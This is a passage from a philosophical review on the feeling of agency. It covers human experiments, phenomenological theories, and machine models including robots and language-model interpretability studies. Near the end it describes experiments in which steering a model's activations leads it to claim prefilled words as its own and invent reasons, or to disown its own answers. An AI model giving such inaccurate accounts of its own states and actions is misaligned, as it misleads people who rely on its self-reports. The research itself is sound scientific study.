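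In one study, 47 people in Berlin bent and straightened a hidden index finger while a virtual hand on a screen copied the movement, either at once or 70, 100 or 200 milliseconds late. They then rated their control from 1 to 6. On half the 480 trials the virtual hand was bright, and on the other half it was so dim that the delay was hard to see. In a second task, participants moved twice, with a delay on only one of the movements. They chose the movement they had felt more agency over and rated their confidence in the choice. The main analysis included the 40 people whose choices were less accurate in the dim condition.

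Ratings of control depended less on the delay when the hand was dim. Going from no delay to 200 milliseconds lowered them by about 2 points when the hand was bright and by about 1.2 when it was dim. To find out why, the researchers compared two models. Write x for the delay a person perceives, c for the longest delay at which they still judge themselves to be in control, and σ for the noise in their perception. The *second-order* model bases the rating on

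Φ(|x − c| / σ),

where Φ converts the distance into the probability that the person's verdict is correct. The *first-order* model uses only the distance |x − c|, and supposes that people apply the rating scale separately to bright and dim trials.

Suppose someone perceives a delay 40 milliseconds shorter than their limit. If σ is 40 milliseconds, the second-order model gives a probability of 0.84 that they were right to claim control. If σ is 80 milliseconds, the probability is 0.69, so they should give a less extreme rating. In the first-order model, the distance from the limit is 40 milliseconds either way. Only the second-order model requires people to represent how noisy their own perception is.

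The first-order model fitted the ratings of control better than the second-order model for 38 of the 40 people. For the confidence ratings, the second-order model fitted better for 24 people and the first-order model for 13, while neither was clearly better for the other three. Constant and colleagues conclude that people estimate their own noise when they rate confidence but not when they rate agency.

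The contrast is striking, but the modelling was exploratory, and outperforming one second-order model doesn't rule out others. When the researchers fitted the first-order model to everyone's ratings together, they got the same noise level, 0.16, for bright and dim trials. With equal noise, the model predicts practically the same ratings in both conditions, so this fit doesn't account for the difference it was meant to explain. It may still describe the overall spread of the ratings better than the second-order model does.

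The instructions are a bigger limitation for our purposes. Participants were told that "agency" meant how much control they had over the virtual hand, and to focus on the timing of its movement. Someone who felt nothing in particular could have followed these instructions by rating how late the hand moved.

If the result holds, it is evidence against these ratings being metacognitive in the strict sense of including an estimate of one's own uncertainty. Carruthers and Shepherd use the word more loosely, for a mind's monitoring of its own actions, so the result doesn't refute them. It is a problem for anyone who treats ratings as reports of the feeling that Legaspi and Toyoizumi describe, because their measure of that feeling, the CCE, increases with the precision of the signals. Constant and colleagues allow that a calculation of this kind may underlie the feeling of agency while ratings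 come from a different calculation, but in that case the ratings are not simply reports of the feeling.

### Confidence about movements and effects

Confidence ratings can also help compare people's sense of control over a movement with their sense of control over its effect. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2025), people swung a hidden lever to throw a virtual ball, tied to a pole, at a target behind the pole. Each trial had two throws, and on one of them the screen showed either the lever at the wrong angle or the ball on the wrong path. The false path still hit the target if the real throw did, so participants couldn't use hits to tell which throw had been altered. They chose the throw they had felt more in control of and rated their confidence. The study tested 52 people and analysed data from 40, each of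 whom did 504 trials.

The program adjusted the size of the distortions to keep people's choices about 71% correct in both conditions. This let the researchers measure how well confidence distinguished correct choices from mistakes. They used a ratio that equals 1 when confidence draws on all the information behind the choice. The ratio averaged 0.84 for distorted movements and 0.82 for distorted ball paths, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by more than five to one.

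People who were good at this for movements weren't noticeably better at it for ball paths (r = 0.06). Charalampaki and colleagues cautiously suggest that the two kinds of control involve partly separate processes. But they chose their sample size to detect differences between averages, and the confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.26 to 0.36, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Electrical activity at the scalp also differed between the conditions when participants made their choices. That might reflect two kinds of agency, or just that participants had seen a crooked lever in one condition and a stray ball in the other.

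These results show that people know something about how good their own answers are, so they were probably not just guessing, which is what blindsight patients believe they are doing. This is good evidence that participants had access to the information. The results do not show whether participants *felt* more in control of one throw, because someone who only noticed that the lever looked wrong would choose the same throw with the same confidence.

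### Moving slightly too soon

Researchers can also study the feeling by moving a person's body just before they would have moved it themselves. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes did this in 2019 by stimulating people's muscles electrically in a reaction-time task. Stimulation about 160 milliseconds after a visual signal made people respond about 80 milliseconds faster than usual. People reported more agency with this timing than with the earlier stimulation that muscle-stimulation devices normally use, and could feel that they had started the movement themselves.

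They were partly wrong, because the device had moved them first. Since they were about to make the same movement, the outcome matched their intention, and the mismatch in time was small. Comparator accounts and accounts based on a match between goal and result would both predict some feeling of agency here. The case resembles Haggard and Clark's experiment, in which a magnetic pulse pre-empted people's own movements and binding disappeared. But the two experiments differed in the timing, the kind of stimulation and the task, so only a study that measured both binding and the feeling of agency in the same people could support the conclusion that people can feel agency without binding.

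Muscle stimulation is useful because it separates the feeling of agency from the facts about who started a movement, but it probably doesn't separate the feeling from the brain's representation of those facts. If the brain mistakes the device's movement for its own, the person has both a false representation of what caused the movement and a matching feeling. To find out whether the representation is enough for the feeling, an experimenter would have to change one without changing the other.

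### Giving instructions to a computer

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, report an apparent separation between the feeling and the judgment of agency. They built on an experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which one person's key press prompted another person to press a key. The first person showed binding for the second person's action, but neither person showed binding for the final outcome. Didion and colleagues replaced the second person with a computer.

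In their first study, which ran online, a key press produced a beep, then the computer played a voice naming a direction, and finally a square moved in that direction. On average, the 35 participants underestimated the interval between the press and the beep and overestimated the interval between the voice and the movement. Their estimates of the interval between the beep and the voice showed no reliable error.

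The second study used a game, and its analysis included 47 participants. In the *specific* condition, participants pressed the left or right arrow key, the computer repeated the direction aloud, and a character moved that way to win or lose points. In the *general* condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. Participants estimated the interval either between the key press and the voice or between the voice and the movement. After every 18 trials, they also rated from 0 to 4 how much they felt they had caused the character to move.

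On average, participants underestimated the first interval by 42 milliseconds (p = 0.006) and overestimated the second, after an adjustment for its length, by 31 milliseconds (p = 0.059). Choosing the direction made no significant difference to either estimate, but it made a large difference to the ratings. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction and won points, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer chose. Didion and colleagues conclude that participants judged that they had caused the outcome without feeling agency over it.

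This follows only if binding measures the feeling of agency, which its critics deny. Even if it does, the study measured the wrong interval for this purpose. Participants judged the gap between the voice and the movement, both of which the computer produced after the key press, and not the gap between the key press and the movement. A person could feel that *her key press* moved the character without the gap between the voice and the movement seeming any shorter.

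The statistics are also a problem. Didion and colleagues first used a regression to predict people's errors from the length of each interval, then tested whether the remaining errors differed from zero. If they fitted one ordinary regression to all the intervals, as their description suggests, the remaining errors must average zero overall, so if those on one interval average below zero, those on another must average above it. They say that the raw errors showed a similar pattern, but these had no proper baseline, because the voice and the movement never occurred without a key press. A p-value of 0.059 is also weak evidence that binding was absent.

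The rating is also ambiguous. Pressing the space bar did make the character move, so someone who said "I did not cause the movement" was presumably thinking about its direction. And the researchers asked how far people *felt* they had caused the movement, but treat the answers as judgments. The study shows that choosing a direction can change what people say about their agency without detectably changing how they perceive these intervals. We would need further evidence to show that this difference between two measures is a difference between a feeling and a judgment.

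### How to isolate the feeling

To test whether a causal representation is enough for a sense of agency, researchers would need a condition in which the representation is intact but the feeling is absent. They would have to show, with evidence other than the person's reports, that her brain still attributes the tone to her own press and uses that information normally, for instance to predict the next tone or correct a mistake. Reddy's observation that people slow down after their own errors, but not after errors an experimenter inserts, suggests one possible source of such evidence.

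Some existing cases come close to showing a person whose brain represents her as being in control while she feels that she isn't. The anarchic-hand patient who said "It just doesn't feel like me" still knew who was moving the hand, but perhaps only from looking at it, so the case doesn't show that the brain's usual representation of agency was intact. Fourneret and Jeannerod's drawing task is good evidence of unconscious monitoring, but it doesn't show this mismatch.

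A more promising design would adapt the ball-throwing study's method of adjusting difficulty. Researchers could find two conditions in which people are equally good at telling which movements they control, then ask how strong the feeling of control is in each. If the feeling were much weaker in one condition, accuracy alone couldn't explain the difference. Charalampaki and colleagues equalized accuracy but asked people how confident they were in their choice, not how strongly they felt in control.

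Even a clear result from that experiment would be open to Block's objection to arguments from blindsight, because the weaker condition might have reduced access along with experience. To isolate *phenomenal* consciousness, researchers would need an agentive superblindsighter, someone who could use the knowledge that she made the tone as well as anyone else but sincerely said that making it felt like nothing. None of these studies found such a person, and none took the first step towards finding one by asking participants separately what they knew and what they felt. If researchers did find her, they would still have to decide whether to believe her, since a functionalist could say that she has the experience and describes it badly. Apart from her report, her behaviour would give no evidence against this, because by hypothesis it would be the same as everyone else's.

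## What must a subject be able to experience in order to feel in control?

An agentive superblindsighter might lack only the feeling of control, much as some colour-blind people cannot experience red. Or she might lack a more basic capacity that anyone would need to feel in control, however well their actions went. Philosophers have proposed four such capacities: having experiences that are one's own from the start, experiencing events as extended in time, feeling one's body, and having something at stake.

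### Whose experience is it?

Jean-Paul Sartre describes counting the cigarettes in a case. While he counts, he is thinking about the cigarettes, not about himself. Yet if someone asked what he was doing, he would immediately say that he was counting. Sartre concludes that he was aware of his counting all along, without attending to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* describes *pre-reflective self-awareness* as an implicit awareness that people have before they reflect on their experience. Dan Zahavi, one of its main defenders today, holds that all experience includes it, so that what it is like to taste chocolate is always what it is like *for me*. On this view, if a feeling of control is an experience, the subject must be implicitly aware of it as their own before reflecting on it.

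Phenomenologists also argue against higher-order theories like those Mylopoulos draws on, in which a second mental state makes the first one conscious by representing it. If the second state has to be conscious, it needs a third to represent it, and so on. If it is unconscious, they ask why adding one unconscious state to another should produce an experience. That is a fair question, but their own answer doesn't explain much either. They hold that self-awareness is simply part of what experience is, which Uriah Kriegel calls an appeal to an "intrinsic glow".

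Sartre's quick reply is also weaker evidence than it looks. The superblindsighter would reply just as quickly, because she knows what she is doing.

*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) lists five features of pre-reflective self-awareness. There is something it is like to have it, it comes before reflection, it doesn't take itself as an object, it presents experience as mine, and it flows in time. Rousse distinguishes it from *reflective self-consciousness*, the capacity to make up one's own mind and answer for the result. On this view, a cat that expects food when it hears a tin opener has experiences but can't ask whether its expectation is justified. The cat might have a feeling of agency without being able to form a judgment of agency.

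The best counter-case is Thomas Metzinger's speculation, reported by Rousse, that the first three features could occur without the experience seeming to be *mine*. Other critics mention infancy, meditation and hallucinogens. According to the encyclopedia, these are exceptions only if "for me" means something fairly rich. If it just means that someone has the experience first-hand, exceptions are hard to find. Alweiss (2022) thinks that there is then no second phenomenon. Experience may well relate to me, but I don't also sense what it is like for me to have it.

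On the thin reading, the requirement is hard to dispute but uninformative, because people need thin self-awareness to feel anything, not just to feel in control. A headache is mine in this sense, and so is an inserted thought, although the patient denies having produced it. According to *Self and consciousness*, the philosophers Henrich and Pothast even regarded basic self-awareness as anonymous, partly because an ego is normally an agent and nobody initiates or controls this awareness. The richer reading is more plausible as a requirement specific to feeling in control. A meditator who had lost all sense of self might notice that walking was going on, but it's hard to see how they could feel in control of it.

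### From intention to result

To count to twelve, Sartre must still be aware at "seven" of having just reached "six". Edmund Husserl thought that all experience has this structure. Someone listening to a melody hears the present note, remains aware of the last one as just past (*retention*) and anticipates the next (*protention*). Similarly, if I press a button and a tone follows, I must still be aware of the press when the tone sounds for the tone to seem like its result. A subject whose experience consisted of disconnected instants would experience an urge, then a moving finger, then a noise, without experiencing any of them as leading to the next.

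Husserl rejected Franz Brentano's earlier view that we use memory or imagination to construct the melody. On a view like Brentano's, a subject could construct the episode of pressing the key too. The intention, the press and the tone might all appear in a single momentary thought, since a brief state can represent something that lasts longer. It isn't obvious that this thought would feel any different from our own experience, though Husserl's followers would say that the subject merely knows what happened.

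The requirement is also too strong if it includes the result. The volunteers with a paralysed limb felt that they were trying to move it, although it did not move. The result also does not have to come soon. Someone who plants a bulb in October may feel in March that the daffodil is her doing, though no single experience has lasted all winter. The temporal requirement seems most plausible for steering an ongoing action, because correcting a movement requires some sense of where it has just been and where it is heading.

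Husserl's account also implies that reflection always comes slightly after the experience, so a person who reflects on their own acting finds an experience that was already there but unnoticed. Carruthers disputes this claim for the feeling of agency.

### Calculating with closed eyes

Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that people experience their bodies less as objects than as a set of things they can do. Someone reaching for a hammer doesn't have to find their hand first, and can tell whether the hammer is within reach or two steps away. Miller (2025) argues in *An Eye for an 'I'* that agency itself requires a sense of embodiment, because agents must be able to sense and manipulate the world they live in. If that is right, the *feeling* of agency may well require a sense of embodiment too.

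Purely mental acts are a good test. Suppose a woman lies still with her eyes closed and counts down from 100 in sevens. She decides to begin, notices a mistake at 79 and stops when she likes. She probably feels in control of the calculation, and she certainly feels more in control of it than of a song stuck in her head.

Metzinger (2017), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, argues that such acts don't involve events on any "sensory sheet", such as the skin or the retina. He thinks they are rare. He explains their feel with an *epistemic agent model*, an extra layer that sometimes appears briefly in a person's conscious model of themselves. *M-Autonomy*, a commentary on his work, quotes a definition of this layer as a model of the system as something that actively builds and controls its own knowledge. So the woman would feel in control because her self-model represents her as working something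 out.

A defender of the bodily requirement can point out that the person counting silently may be frowning, holding her breath or mouthing the numbers, and that her sense of effort may come from these. Pezzulo (2018), in the commentary *The Problem of Mental Action*, notes that theories on which the action system contributes to perception, memory and decision-making are growing in popularity. If these theories are right, silent counting might use some of the machinery for counting aloud, but that doesn't mean it produces the same bodily feelings. She may also have learned to count on her fingers, but her body need not be part of what she feels when she counts now.

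Walking with a rehabilitation robot falls between mental and bodily action. In *Voluntary initiation of movement*, Grüneberg, Kadone and Suzuki (2015) discuss patients who can't walk unaided. When a patient tries to take a step, sensors detect faint electrical activity in the leg muscles, and a motorized frame moves the legs. The frame moves only if the patient tries. Grüneberg and his colleagues conclude that there is a conscious act of starting a movement, which doesn't depend on whether the body then moves. They distinguish this act from the sense of agency as usually understood, which they regard as an after-effect of motor processes.

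Their evidence that the *conscious* act starts the walking is that these patients can no longer start walking automatically. This isn't conclusive, because an injury could weaken the signal to the legs while leaving the unconscious preparation intact. The case does suggest that someone can experience starting an action before getting any feedback from it. But the patient is still trying to move a body, so the woman doing sums remains the better counterexample, though her case doesn't show that a subject who had *never* had a body could feel in control.

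### Does anything have to matter?

If Sartre didn't care how many cigarettes there were, or whether he counted them correctly, it would be odd to say he felt the counting was going well. One might therefore think that a subject can feel in control only if success and failure matter to them.

Rousse makes a related point about moral responsibility. Some philosophers have speculated that a system without experience might competently follow norms and correct its mistakes. Rousse says such a system would lack the "experiential skin in the game" needed to care about being wrong. By the same reasoning, a system that detected its failures but didn't mind them might monitor its control without feeling in control.

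Feeling in control doesn't seem to require caring about the result. People click pens and hum without caring whether they succeed, and they don't seem to feel any less in control. They might be annoyed if the pen jammed, but they might also just be surprised. Someone who is too depressed to care whether the dishes get washed may still feel that they are washing them. Feeling in control may require some difference for the subject between succeeding and failing at what they are trying to do, but an experience of trying might already supply that.

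Feeling in control doesn't require effort either. The cyclist on a still day felt in control with hardly any effort, and counting to twelve takes little.

### Metzinger's invisible model

Metzinger denies that selves exist, but he says the experience of being a self does exist. His general theory explains this experience by a model that a system has of itself.

In *Precis of Being No One*, Metzinger first explains the experience of a world, then that of a self. He argues that the simplest conscious experience requires three things: a single coherent model of reality, a "window of presence" that makes the model's contents seem to be happening now, and transparency, meaning that the system doesn't recognize the model as a model. Together, these make a world seem simply to be there. If the model also includes the system itself, and that part is transparent too, the system identifies with the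 body in the model and so feels like someone.

Transparency alone can't make a self-model conscious. A thermostat can't recognize its temperature reading as a representation either, since it can't recognize anything. Metzinger needs the other two conditions to explain why a person's self-model is conscious and a thermostat's reading isn't. All three conditions describe how representations are organized and what the system can find out about them. If they are enough for experience, a functional description is enough to specify a felt self. Critics will say a system could meet all three conditions and still feel nothing.

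A subject can have an experience of being someone without feeling in control. In *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, Blanke and Metzinger (2009) propose that the simplest such experience consists of identifying with a body as a whole, seeming to be located somewhere, and having a perspective that originates there. This perspective can be purely geometrical, like a camera's. In a stronger kind of perspective, which comes later, the system represents itself as *directed* at something. They speculate that this stronger kind requires an experience of controlling one's attention.

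Some of their evidence comes from an experiment by Bigna Lenggenhager and her colleagues. A camera filmed people from behind, and a headset showed them their own backs in front of them. An experimenter stroked their backs, so they saw and felt the strokes at the same time. People tended to identify with the body in front of them and to misjudge their own position as closer to it. This didn't happen when the strokes they saw were out of time with the ones they felt, and it happened less, if at all, when they saw a rectangular object instead of a body. Neurological patients with out-of-body experiences also identify with an illusory body, which often seems to float above the real one.

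People's experience of where and who they are can therefore change while they aren't doing anything. Blanke and Metzinger conclude that agency helps to bring about minimal selfhood but isn't part of it. They compare agency to the hand that strikes a match. The flame needs oxygen, but a machine could strike the match instead. They say that even an artificial system with no means of acting could, in principle, have a minimal self.

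The evidence doesn't quite show that selfhood survives without any sense of agency. The participants weren't acting on the virtual body, but they had acted all their lives and could presumably still feel that they were able to move. Showing it would require someone who lacked that feeling too. Blanke and Metzinger also describe minimal selfhood as the experience of being an entity "capable of global self-control and attention". They can distinguish being capable of control from exercising it, but their description still requires the capacity.

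Even if they are right that there can be a sense of self without agency, it doesn't follow that there can be agency without a sense of self. They allow that agency might be *sufficient* for minimal selfhood. If it is, anyone who feels in control must also have a felt sense of self.

### Acting to stay an agent

Ezequiel Di Paolo and Thomas Buhrmann defend an *enactive* account, on which a subject exists only through its activity. They object that if matching predictions with feedback were enough to produce a feeling of agency, thermostats and simple robots would have it. They start instead from living things. A cell regulates what passes through its membrane and dies if it stops, so some events are good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks of them.

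They find a similar organization in behaviour. A person's skills and habits form a network of *sensorimotor schemes*, patterns of activity involving the body and its surroundings. Schemes fade without practice, and many depend on others, as driving to work depends on picking up the keys. Using a scheme helps preserve the network that makes a person the agent they are. So an act is mine because performing it helps sustain me as an agent, and my brain doesn't have to check whose act it was.

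On Di Paolo and Buhrmann's account, the ordinary feeling of control is a feeling that nothing is in the way. A person can lose it in two ways. Someone dribbling a deflated basketball can't perform the action properly, and loses the feeling of controlling it. If the ball is fine but hits a loose floorboard, the arm movements are right but the ball doesn't come back, so the person loses the feeling of agency over the result. Effort corresponds to the work of restoring stability. Di Paolo and Buhrmann predict that a long series of copying and pasting will feel most effortful at first and then more automatic, until the person tires. They think a comparator model implies the opposite for agency, which should feel stronger as the errors shrink.

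The account treats bodily activity and having something at stake as much more fundamental than Metzinger does. It also rules out a subject that has never been able to act. An enactivist can add that the people in the full-body illusion weren't inactive, because even standing still requires constant balancing. Mental arithmetic is harder for the account to accommodate, but Di Paolo and Buhrmann allow that selecting a scheme can affect the agent even when no movement follows.

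Di Paolo and Buhrmann seem to go too far in holding that a judgment of agency can be wrong but the pre-reflective feeling can't be, because nobody else can perform my act. People have felt that they started movements that a muscle stimulator had started, and participants in the "helping hands" experiment felt some agency over another person's arms. Di Paolo and Buhrmann could treat these reports as judgments. They could also say that hearing "wave hello" partly engages the participant's own scheme for waving. But that scheme didn't move the hands the participant saw.

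The step from self-maintenance to experience is also doubtful. Di Paolo and Buhrmann argue that a system with its own norms has a perspective, and that we can therefore speak of it as having experiences. But a company also regulates its dealings with the outside world to survive, its departments depend on one another, and it collapses if it stops trading. Hardly anyone thinks a company feels in control of its sales. Di Paolo and Buhrmann could reply that a company has the wrong kind of organization, but then they need to explain which kind produces feeling, and why.

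### Taking the experience away

For each of the four capacities, we can ask how much of it a system could have if it felt nothing.

| Capacity | What a functional description captures | What it seems to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The system has access to its own states that others lack | There being something it is like *for* the system |
| Extension in time | It stores the last few moments and predicts the next | Hearing the tone as the completion of the press |
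| Bodily feeling | It represents its limbs and what they can reach | What moving feels like |
| Stake | It has goals, and works to preserve itself | Minding when it fails |

Time, body and stake can each be described without mentioning experience. Rousse notes that researchers have proposed feedback loops, memory and self-modelling as mechanisms for holding experience together over time. An engineer could build any of these without deciding whether the resulting system would feel anything. People also do much of this unconsciously, such as when they keep their balance.

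Pre-reflective self-awareness is different, because Zahavi and other phenomenologists wouldn't accept the functional version as a description of it. By their definition, any system that has it is phenomenally conscious. The superblindsighter could remember the press as just past, know where her finger was and want the tone to sound, but on their view she wouldn't feel in control unless all this was like something for her. Metzinger would say that it is like something for her if her model of herself and her world is coherent, present and transparent.

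## Do machines already represent their own agency?

Some researchers have tried to build a sense of agency into machines, or at least the computations behind it.

Legaspi and colleagues call their programme *synthetic agency*. They define the sense of agency in people as a subjective experience, but they say an AI has *first-person* agency if it can infer whether it caused an outcome itself or someone or something else did. A machine that performed this computation would have both a causal representation and an ownership predicate, but the definition does not require it to feel in control.

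Legaspi and colleagues want such machines because people may feel less in control when an AI takes over part of a task. Suppose a car keeps nudging its driver back into the lane. To decide when to hold back, the car needs an estimate of how much control the driver feels, which they call *second-person* agency. They think the car could predict this better if it also represented its own agency. Keeping track of which corrections were its own would probably be enough for that.

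A 2019 review found that most existing work came from developmental robotics, in which robots learn about their bodies by moving around and predicting what they will sense. The review argued that this work relied too heavily on the comparator and proposed two additions, one of which is counterfactual reasoning. A boy who misses a target with a toy gun but sees it fall anyway will probably take the credit if he is alone, but not if other children are shooting too. To draw that distinction, a robot has to work out whether the target would have fallen without the robot's shot.

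The other addition is a measure of how easily the machine chose its action. Many AI systems assign a probability to each available action, and the *entropy* of these probabilities measures how spread out they are. With two actions at 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 (in units called nats). At 0.97 and 0.03 it is 0.13, and the lower value indicates an easier choice. A machine could use entropy to estimate its own control, as people seem to use ease of selection to judge theirs. These additions were proposals for future systems, and the robots that existed did something simpler.

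### Cancelling one's own noise

A robot's motors make noise when it moves, which can drown out the sounds it needs to detect. Legaspi and colleagues describe robots that deal with this *ego-noise* by learning a forward model, which predicts the noise from information about the robot's movements. If the prediction matches what the microphones pick up, the robot can discount that sound as its own. A mismatch increases the prediction error.

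The robot implements the comparator model. Its forward model represents a causal connection between movement and noise, but the robot doesn't need a separate label to mark noises as its own. The model predicts noise from the movements of the robot's own joints, so any noise those predictions explain comes from the robot.

### What would give a robot a self?

In *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self*, Liesner and Kunde (2021) set two requirements for a robot to have a *minimal self*. It must represent that its activity changes what it senses, and it must pick out one part of the world as its body. They call the human counterparts the sense of agency and the sense of ownership, but require only "corresponding" representations in the robot.

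Liesner and Kunde argue that control isn't enough to identify a body. When someone looks to the left, everything in their visual field shifts, but they don't conclude that the objects they see are part of them. Similarly, a robot may detect that it controls an image in a mirror without having a self. Liesner and Kunde think it also needs "private" signals, which only its own body can produce. If the robot's arm bumps into a table, a bystander can see the collision, but only the robot's pressure-sensitive skin registers the contact. Sensors in the joints could also provide private signals.

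Private signals would help a robot distinguish its arm from a reflection, but not work out who moved the arm. The joint sensors register much the same change whether the robot or an engineer lifts it. Like the patient whose arm the physician raises, the robot needs a record of its own commands, as well as these signals, to work out that it didn't act.

Privacy in this sense also has little to do with experience. If an engineer sent the joint readings to a second robot over a network, the readings would stop being private without any change in the first robot. A person's feelings don't seem to be private merely because they haven't been sent to someone else.

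### A spaceship that rates its own control

*Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated agent that uses an estimate of its own control to decide what to do. The agent plays a video game in which a spaceship descends at a fixed speed and can only move left or right to avoid walls and obstacles. In some places a drift pushes the ship sideways. The colour of the walls marks some of these drifts, but others are unmarked or random.

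The agent has two layers. The lower one moves the ship and compensates for small deviations, while the upper one chooses strategies, such as heading for the middle. Each keeps a score that Kahl and colleagues call its sense of control. The lower layer updates its score by the rule

new score = old score + K × (match − old score),

where "match" is high when the ship has moved as intended and K determines how much weight the latest movement gets. Suppose the old score is 0.8 and a sudden drift lowers the match to 0.2. With K at 0.3 the score falls to 0.62, and with K at 0.7 it falls to 0.38.

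The upper layer's score changes more slowly. Every 50 milliseconds it rises by 0.1 if the lower layer's score is above it, or falls by 0.1 if the lower layer's score is more than 0.1 below it. When the upper score drops below a threshold, the agent switches strategy. For example, if the upper score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and the lower score stays at 0.3, the agent switches after 200 milliseconds. A single brief gust therefore doesn't make the agent switch. After each switch, the agent waits 300 milliseconds before judging the new strategy.

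Kahl and colleagues ran 60 simulations, testing ten versions of the agent in six situations. In most versions, the scores were lower just before a change of strategy than after it, so the changes seemed to restore the agent's estimate of its control. The agent crashed least often when K was 0.5, which balanced the influence of the two layers. Raising the threshold produced more changes of strategy and higher scores, but no fewer crashes, so an agent's estimate of its control could rise without its flying any better. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each combination of agent and situation was apparently run only once.

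The scores represent how reliably the agent's steering has the intended effect. This is causal information, but more general than *this press produced that tone*. The agent doesn't need an ownership predicate, because nobody else is steering. An earlier model by Kahl and Kopp did distinguish an agent's own behaviour from that of others. Kahl and colleagues describe that model's output as a minimal, "non-experiential" form of "mineness", which is a good description of an ownership predicate. They also say that they are not modelling subjective experience as such, although their abstract describes the agent as one that "experiences" a sense of control.

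They suggest that a robot with this architecture could tell a human partner when its sense of control was low and ask for help. Such a report would be useful and would depend on the state it described, but the same is true of a phone's low-battery warning.

### Putting words in a model's mouth

Language models can already produce much more elaborate reports about what they did and why. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, then *post-train* it to reply in the role of an assistant.

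It isn't obvious that such a system acts. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) distinguishes whether a behaviour is an action from the prior question of whether the system is an agent. Researchers can approach the prior question by observing behaviour, as field biologists do, or by studying the underlying mechanism, as physiologists do. The behaviour of language models is an especially poor guide to agency, because they learned to write from people who constantly describe what they did and meant to do. A model could therefore write "I did that" without keeping track of anything it had done.

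In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, altered the internal states of the company's Claude models to see whether their claims about themselves changed. One experiment used *prefilling*, in which someone other than the model writes part of its reply. Lindsey gave a model an ordinary sentence and asked what word came to mind, then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

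A model could reach this answer by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by consulting what it had computed earlier, when it was about to answer. To find out which it does, Lindsey recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, when it was about to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it processed the sentence before the inserted word. The text stayed the same, but the model became less likely to call "bread" an accident. When it said it had meant the word, it also made up a reason for having thought of bread.

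Adding the pattern later, while the model was reading the question about its intention, had no similar effect. Lindsey also compared the result with trials using an unrelated word's pattern, and checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence. So the model's answer seems to depend on whether a matching internal state came before the word.

This closely resembles Wegner and Wheatley's "I Spy" experiment, and the models' answers satisfy Wegner's conditions of priority and consistency. In both experiments, someone claims to have caused an event that another agent brought about, because a fitting thought seems to have preceded it. The resemblance doesn't show that the models feel anything, since the human ratings may not have measured a feeling either.

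### How reliable is the effect?

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, showed the largest effects, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Lindsey tried five strengths of intervention at many layers and reported each model's largest reduction in disavowals, which makes the effects look stronger than they usually are. In Opus 4.1, the intervention worked only within a certain range of layers, and it worked best just over halfway through the network. The experiment also used only one form of prompt, and Lindsey describes the models' introspective abilities in general as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

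A separate experiment tested whether models could notice an injected "thought" when asked to look for one. Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and the standard Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials where nothing was injected. The 20% figure doesn't measure how well a model recognizes its own words. Noticing an injection and recognizing its own words depended most on different layers, so they probably use different mechanisms.

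The inserted-word experiment shows that a model's claim to have meant a word can be causally grounded, because changing the relevant internal state changes the claim. It is less clear that this state represents the word as the model's own doing. Lindsey suggests that part of the network may compare the word in the reply with the model's earlier prediction of what would come next. This would be another comparator, using predictions of text instead of movement.

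A match with a prediction is harder to interpret in a language model than in the noisy robots, because the model learns to predict everyone's words, including the user's. The match doesn't by itself identify the speaker. To mark a word as its own, the model would have to connect the prediction with the assistant's role. Lindsey leaves open how far models connect their internal states with the assistant rather than with others in the conversation. If they don't, the check may show only that "bread" was predictable.

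### Recognizing its own text

A model might also recognize longer pieces of its own writing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this in how certain models are about the next token. Five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, and each then processed all the answers. Every model was most certain, as measured by the entropy of its predictions, on its own answers. Llama-3.1-70B, the base model from which one of the five was post-trained, showed no such effect. The effect was practically absent in the smallest models tested and grew with size.

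G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character to acting as one. During its original training, a model never encounters the consequences of its own output, so it has no reason to distinguish its writing from anyone else's, though post-training might give it a reason. But the effect appeared even after forms of post-training in which the model learned from prepared examples rather than from its own fresh output, so the effect doesn't seem to require experience of acting and seeing what happens.

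Lower entropy is also weak evidence that a model represents a text as its own. People may read their old essays more easily than other people's because the phrasing suits them, even if they have forgotten who wrote them. A model's lower entropy on its own text may likewise reflect familiarity. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that they don't know how models identify their own text.

Their second experiment is closer to a test of self-attribution. It paired open requests, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". When Llama received the open request, it settled on a topic before it began to answer. If the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", it could often report afterwards that someone had prefilled the answer. They then replaced what the model had stored while reading the open request with what it stored while reading the specific one. Before the swap,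 the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that its answer had been prefilled, depending on which of five subject areas was tested. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

Conversely, when Llama chose a food freely, the researchers could lead it to disown its own answer by changing its stored topic to haggis. They produced this error in all eight areas they tried, although the timing of the swap mattered in some.

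The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it. The model therefore seems to compare the topic with the answer only when it has to give a verdict, much as people seldom form a judgment of agency until somebody asks. G. and Lindsey found that the information behind the verdict lay entirely outside the internal signals they had linked to surprise and entropy. So if the drop in entropy were the model's *feeling* of agency and the verdict its *judgment*, the judgment would not be based on the feeling.

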